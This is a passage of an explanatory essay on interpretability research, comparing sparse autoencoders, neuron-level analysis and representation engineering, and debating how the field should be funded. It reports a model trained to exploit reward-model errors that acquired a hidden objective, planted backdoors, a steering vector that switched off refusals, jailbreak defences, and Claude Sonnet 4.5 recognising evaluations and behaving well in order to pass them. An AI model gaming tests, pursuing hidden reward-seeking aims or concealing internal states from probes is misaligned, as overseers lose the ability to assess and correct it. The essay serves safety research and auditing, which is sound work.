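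In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a new way of tracing circuits, which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey's team replaced the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then mapped which features drove which others on a given prompt. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. To test this path, they suppressed the "Texas" features and put in "California" features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state in the middle should not have produced California's capital.

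This is a real finding about how a commercial language model reasons, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that returns have been roughly nothing. But the finding is limited because the substitute only approximates the model, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the forum discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, one participant called the new circuit work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would add direct value to safety.

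The second study was the audit for a planted flaw that Amodei described in his essay. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of satisfying reward models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

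The audit comes closer than any of the essay's five cases to how people want to use interpretability. It doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, and searching that data by meaning also worked well. But an auditor from outside the company might not have the data, and would then have a greater need for tools that work on the model alone.

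### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Much of the essay's case against feature visualization rests on polysemantic neurons, and most of the field would have agreed with that argument in 2025. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because individual neurons seemed so hard to interpret. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated OpenAI project that year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

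In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata cites both figures and argues that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the open language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many neurons that look muddled started with one idea and broadened from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

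Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had traced the detection of curves. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements. Cammarata admits that these figures depend heavily on what counts as one job for a neuron, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis.

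A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer tests. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in a related Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. The researchers still found some neurons that are truly polysemantic.

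*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), produced in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" both in text about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in text about the Gospels, for the evangelist. It would look polysemantic if judged only by the text that makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

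These findings don't refute the BERT study, because its "neurons" were coordinates of the summary that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence, while the 2026 studies concern the units inside MLP blocks. But they weaken the essay's claim that a neuron's role usually can't be explained neatly. They are also awkward for the field, because if they hold up, researchers spent several years building SAEs to untangle units that were much less tangled than they thought.

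Being able to read a model's neurons isn't enough to understand the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed for every token, or piece of text. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons at once, even if each has a one-line description, so the complexity argument still holds here.

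Researchers can reduce the number by studying one behaviour at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. The method doesn't require training a second network first, which removes one source of error in the Dallas result.

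### Practical uses in 2026

Work with neurons has so far shown the same pattern that DeepMind found with SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors without further training. These generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so training a classifier is still the better option when such examples are available.

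Neurons were more useful when nobody knew what to look for. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models flaws such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. A classifier can't do this, because its maker has to choose the behaviour in advance.

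Developers now use interpretability to investigate flaws that nobody planted. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI models on real people and systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey expects the model's written reasoning to become a poorer guide to this, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

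The same update, from December 2026, describes changes that partly match what Hendrycks and Hiscott asked for. Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking whole networks down into parts that people can understand. It now gives more weight to studying models at several levels of abstraction and to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But Lindsey's first reason for the change is that present-day safety work needs interpretability, which is hard to reconcile with planning as if the field "will not work out".

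## Representation engineering and the researchers' replies

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering (RepE) as an alternative, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, set out the approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023). The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls its two parts reading and control. Reading means finding where a model represents a concept such as honesty, and control means changing that representation to change what the model does.

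### From two prompts to a steering vector

To find how a model represents honesty, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in telling the model to be honest or dishonest. They attach the same statement to both and record the activations, h, as the model processes it. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels out whatever the two runs share, such as the topic. Zou and colleagues then use principal component analysis to find the direction v along which these differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The reading score for any new text is the dot product v·h.

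A simpler variant takes v to be the difference between the average honest and average dishonest activations. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with an honest average of (2.5, 1) and a dishonest average of (0.5, 1.5):

v = (2.5, 1) − (0.5, 1.5) = (2, −0.5)

The midpoint between the averages is (1.5, 1.25), which scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 2.375. A new text with h = (1, 1) scores 1.5, which puts it on the dishonest side. To steer the model towards honesty, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations. With α = 0.5:

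h' = h + αv = (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −0.5) = (2, 0.75)

The new score is 3.625, on the honest side.

That rise is not evidence of honesty, because adding αv always raises the score by α(v·v), whatever v represents, so researchers have to check what the model writes afterwards. Zou and colleagues found that a direction can track a concept accurately but give little control over the model. When they looked for a direction that tracks which of two situations is preferable, logistic regression found the most accurate one, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's behaviour.

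### The results the essay credits to RepE

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that they have used RepE to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge, be more honest and resist attacks, and to "edit AIs' values". They give no figures, but papers Hendrycks co-wrote do. The honesty and robustness figures below come from Zou and colleagues, and the unlearning figures from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). *Utility Engineering* (2025) is the closest match for the claim about values.

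| Aim | Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, correct answers on TruthfulQA | 35.9% | 54.0% |
| Robustness | Vicuna-13B, harmful requests refused despite an adversarial suffix | 16% | 83% |
| Unlearning | Yi-34B, correct answers on hazardous biology (guessing gives 25%) | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Value editing | Llama-3.1-8B, agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly | 73.2% | 90.6% |

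For the honesty result, Zou and colleagues ran each question under both an honest and a dishonest prompt and steered the model by the difference between the resulting activations, which more than tripled the computation required. A fixed vector, as in the two-neuron example, scored lower, at 42.4 per cent on TruthfulQA. That test measures whether a model's answers are true, which Zou and colleagues themselves distinguish from honesty, which means stating what the model believes.

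With no attack under way, the defence slightly reduced the share of harmless requests the model followed, from 94 per cent to 88. Zou and colleagues used attacks not designed to beat this defence, so the robustness result of 83 per cent may not hold against a determined attacker.

The same experiment provides the paper's best evidence that a top-down method can explain why a model fails. Even when a jailbreak worked, the model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. The model still recognised the harm, but the jailbreak had broken the link between recognising it and refusing. A chatbot tricked into helping the burglar would still represent the request as harmful, and a monitor could use that representation.

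To make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge, researchers retrained part of it so that its activations on hazardous text moved in a "novice" direction. They calculated this direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. General knowledge fell slightly, from 72.9 to 69.0 on MMLU. In a later version, RMU, the researchers pushed activations in a random direction instead, and the method still worked. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods as "feature-agnostic". The success of a random direction suggests that a developer can disrupt a model's knowledge without understanding how the model represents it.

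The knowledge may also remain in the model after unlearning. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that unlearning should be called "knowledge suppression", because undoing suppression is easier than relearning lost knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, linear probes recovered almost none of the knowledge, which is some evidence that it does not remain. But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) recovered most of it from RMU models by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples.

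If the essay's value-editing result is the one in *Utility Engineering*, it didn't come from RepE. That paper used ordinary fine-tuning on the model's answers and mentions RepE only as something to try later. Zou and colleagues did use RepE to make models behave better in text-based games, but it lowered the models' immorality scores by only about 4 to 7 per cent.

### How reliable steering is

Later test results have been less favorable for steering than for reading. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the same vector could work well on one input and poorly on another. For several concepts, a reasonable change to the prompt made the vector fail. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors helped on average but often pushed individual answers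 in the wrong direction.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Potts co-wrote, compared methods for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour. Simple methods such as the difference of means were among the best at detecting concepts, and SAEs were not competitive. For changing behaviour, however, prompting outperformed every method that works on activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise SAEs for performing worse than a simple baseline. By that standard, activation steering also falls short, because it performed worse than prompting.

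Steering is still useful where asking the model won't work, such as when a model detects that it is being tested. But its effects vary between inputs, which is a concern if the essay is right about unusual cases. A vector that makes a model more honest on average may make it less honest in the situation that matters.

### Removing layers

Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott call "a strong argument" for representation engineering. They infer that individual components are less informative than the organization between them. Zou and colleagues had gone further, calling such findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

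The design of these networks explains much of the effect. Each layer adds its output to a running total, x, and passes the total on:

x + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Removing one layer deletes one term and disturbs the later ones, but most of the sum survives. This doesn't show that layers are a poor way to explain the model, just as an airliner's ability to fly with one engine off doesn't show that engines are a poor way to explain flight.

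The finding does favour RepE in one respect. A direction in the running total can survive the loss of a layer that contributes to it, so it may be steadier to measure than the layer's own contribution. Redundancy also makes circuit research harder. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a whole model.

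But McGrath and colleagues discovered the compensation by intervening on components, so it is odd to cite it as a reason not to study them. Similar overall behaviour can also hide exceptions, since a model that has lost a layer might handle ordinary requests as before but fail on rare ones.

### Traits nobody thought to name

RepE can let an operator measure and control a trait that someone has named. Under the standard in Hendrycks's textbook, that people should know enough to use a system safely, this is a useful kind of understanding, as long as the measurement tracks the named trait. Zou and colleagues report some reasons to doubt that it does. Their immorality indicator responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they conceded that it may not reliably track intent. Their lie detector also responded when the model was only discussing the consequences of a lie.

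A control can also have effects that its label doesn't suggest. When Zou and colleagues added a "happiness" vector to LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Adding a sadness vector left it at 0. An operator who knew only that the control adjusted the model's mood would not have expected it to switch off refusals. Finding out why requires looking more closely at how the model connects mood and refusal.

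A trait that nobody has thought of is a harder problem for RepE, because a researcher must first choose a concept and write prompts about it. Nanda trained a small network to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used with clocks, and found from its weights that it was using trigonometric identities. He told 80,000 Hours that he "had no idea that was going to be there", and nobody would have written contrasting prompts for it.

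SAEs suit this situation better because they don't need a concept chosen in advance, though people still have to notice the feature that matters. Google DeepMind now recommends dividing the work in roughly this way. Its researchers consider SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but prefer to build a dataset when they already know what they are looking for. The hidden-objective audit required discovery, but researchers already knew what to look for in the test on harmful requests.

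### Direct replies to the essay

Few people have answered the essay by name. The replies are the footnote by Williams and colleagues, a forum post and some readers' comments. Nanda, Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and Tom McGrath, all prominent interpretability researchers, do not appear to have published a direct reply.

*SAE vs. RepE* is a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often debate. Its author doesn't see why the two methods can't coexist. The post cites the experiment with Dallas and Austin, and Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that talked constantly about the bridge after researchers amplified one SAE feature. These examples show that SAE features can control a model, but they only partly answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, which is about priorities.

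One commenter on the post thought funders should support work on the known defects of SAEs and comparisons with strong baselines, but not further applications of SAEs to new models. The commenter also noticed that the researchers in the Dallas experiment had multiplied the Texas features by −2 to replace Texas with China, when setting them to zero should have been enough if the SAE had isolated the concept cleanly. The commenter still thought the paper was great.

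Two readers replied under the newsletter copy on AI Frontiers, both drawing on their own research. One objected that RepE assumes a concept has the same straight direction everywhere in a model. The reader suggested that the direction may bend in ambiguous or biased contexts, so that a fixed vector fails where people most need it. That would fit the uneven results of Tan and colleagues, though other explanations are possible.

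The other reader had studied a small Llama model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Removing 13 of the 15 SAE features that looked meaningful had almost no effect, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict. But when the reader grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. If that holds up, researchers can start from small parts and arrive at the kind of population-level pattern that RepE studies. Zou and colleagues allowed that the two approaches could overlap.

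### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the most important shift in the field since the essay, though it was not a reply to it. DeepMind's team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as their main aim, saying that progress towards it, including their own, had been disappointing. They now pick a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They still regard the older goal as "one bet among several" and don't want others to stop pursuing it.

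Their leading example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The team had derived the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of investment.

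This is close to the recipe in Zou and colleagues' paper, and it supports top-down methods better than anything in the essay. It also shows that these methods depend on a good guess, since nobody could have written the prompts without first suspecting that the model was recognising the tests. The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because steering removed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because the intervention may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, as adding happiness did to LLaMA. DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects "a core difficulty".

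DeepMind's researchers say this work isn't mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, but they think interpretability researchers were the right people to do it because they had experience with a model's internals. This complicates the essay's advice, because a funder who had cut the field in 2025 when its grand aim looked hopeless might also have lost the people who later repaired a safety test by other means.

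### In defence of the ambitious programme

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered the pragmatists the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives an incomplete and often misleading picture. He says a real debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks a fix is more likely to keep working if people know why it worked.

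In 2022 researchers traced a simple grammatical behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so by training new models designed to have few connections, rather than by simplifying an existing model. The team next aims to build an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018. Gao admits that full understanding "might not even be possible", and says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available measures of success.

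A commenter on Gao's post argued that answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it could overturn the answer, which means understanding all of its detail. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers instead, the commenter couldn't see how this differed from the pragmatic approach. The objection is similar to the essay's complexity argument, but the commenter wanted to keep ambitious research as one approach among several because it might carry over to very different systems.

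Another commenter warned that if developers train a model using a simple method's output, such as a probe's score, they reward the model for hiding what the probe detects. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead. This is a good reason to be careful about training against probes, and it applies equally to RepE. Gao's evidence from small models doesn't settle whether the ambitious programme can deliver that deeper understanding in time.

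### The dispute over funding

Hendrycks and Hiscott end their essay by trying to explain why mechanistic interpretability attracts so much support. They divide AI researchers into "neats", who want a complete and orderly account of how a system works, and "scruffies", who accept messy systems that perform well. In their view, the field appeals to neats but lacks "plausible research upside". They add that its share of attention should depend on its track record, not mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them.

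Gao fits the description of a neat quite well, but Nanda doesn't. He compares his field to biology, which lacks the elegant laws of physics, and his team tries prompting before more elaborate methods. A researcher's taste may explain why they chose a subject, but it can't show whether the subject is worth funding. Hendrycks helped invent RepE, which could just as easily explain his preference for it.

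The history of the scruffies is also evidence against funding research by its track record. Potts recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and a funder who judged the field by its results then would have dropped it. Most fields with poor results don't go on to transform technology, so the record should still count for something. Potts thinks interpretability's record is better than critics say. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a leading one, and the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns later helped researchers design better language models. These examples contradict the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent", but they made AI more capable, so a funder who cares only about safety could reasonably ignore them.

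Hendrycks used to be more accommodating of mechanistic interpretability. In 2022 he argued for a diversified portfolio of safety research, and the 2023 RepE paper says "we should have research on mechanistic interpretability" alongside representation reading. Both statements are compatible with cutting the field's funding, since diversifying would mean giving it less if it already takes too large a share. But a portfolio can sensibly include research that will probably fail if the possible payoff is large enough. "Assume it will not work out" is therefore good advice for someone writing a safety plan, but a poor guide to how much money such research deserves.

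Nanda has moved somewhat closer to the essay's view of the field's chances. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, he said he had once thought the field had a low chance of being "an incredibly big deal" and now thought it had a high chance of being "a medium big deal". He did not want people to conclude that they should "massively scale down" investment. A modest cut would fit both his position and the essay's.
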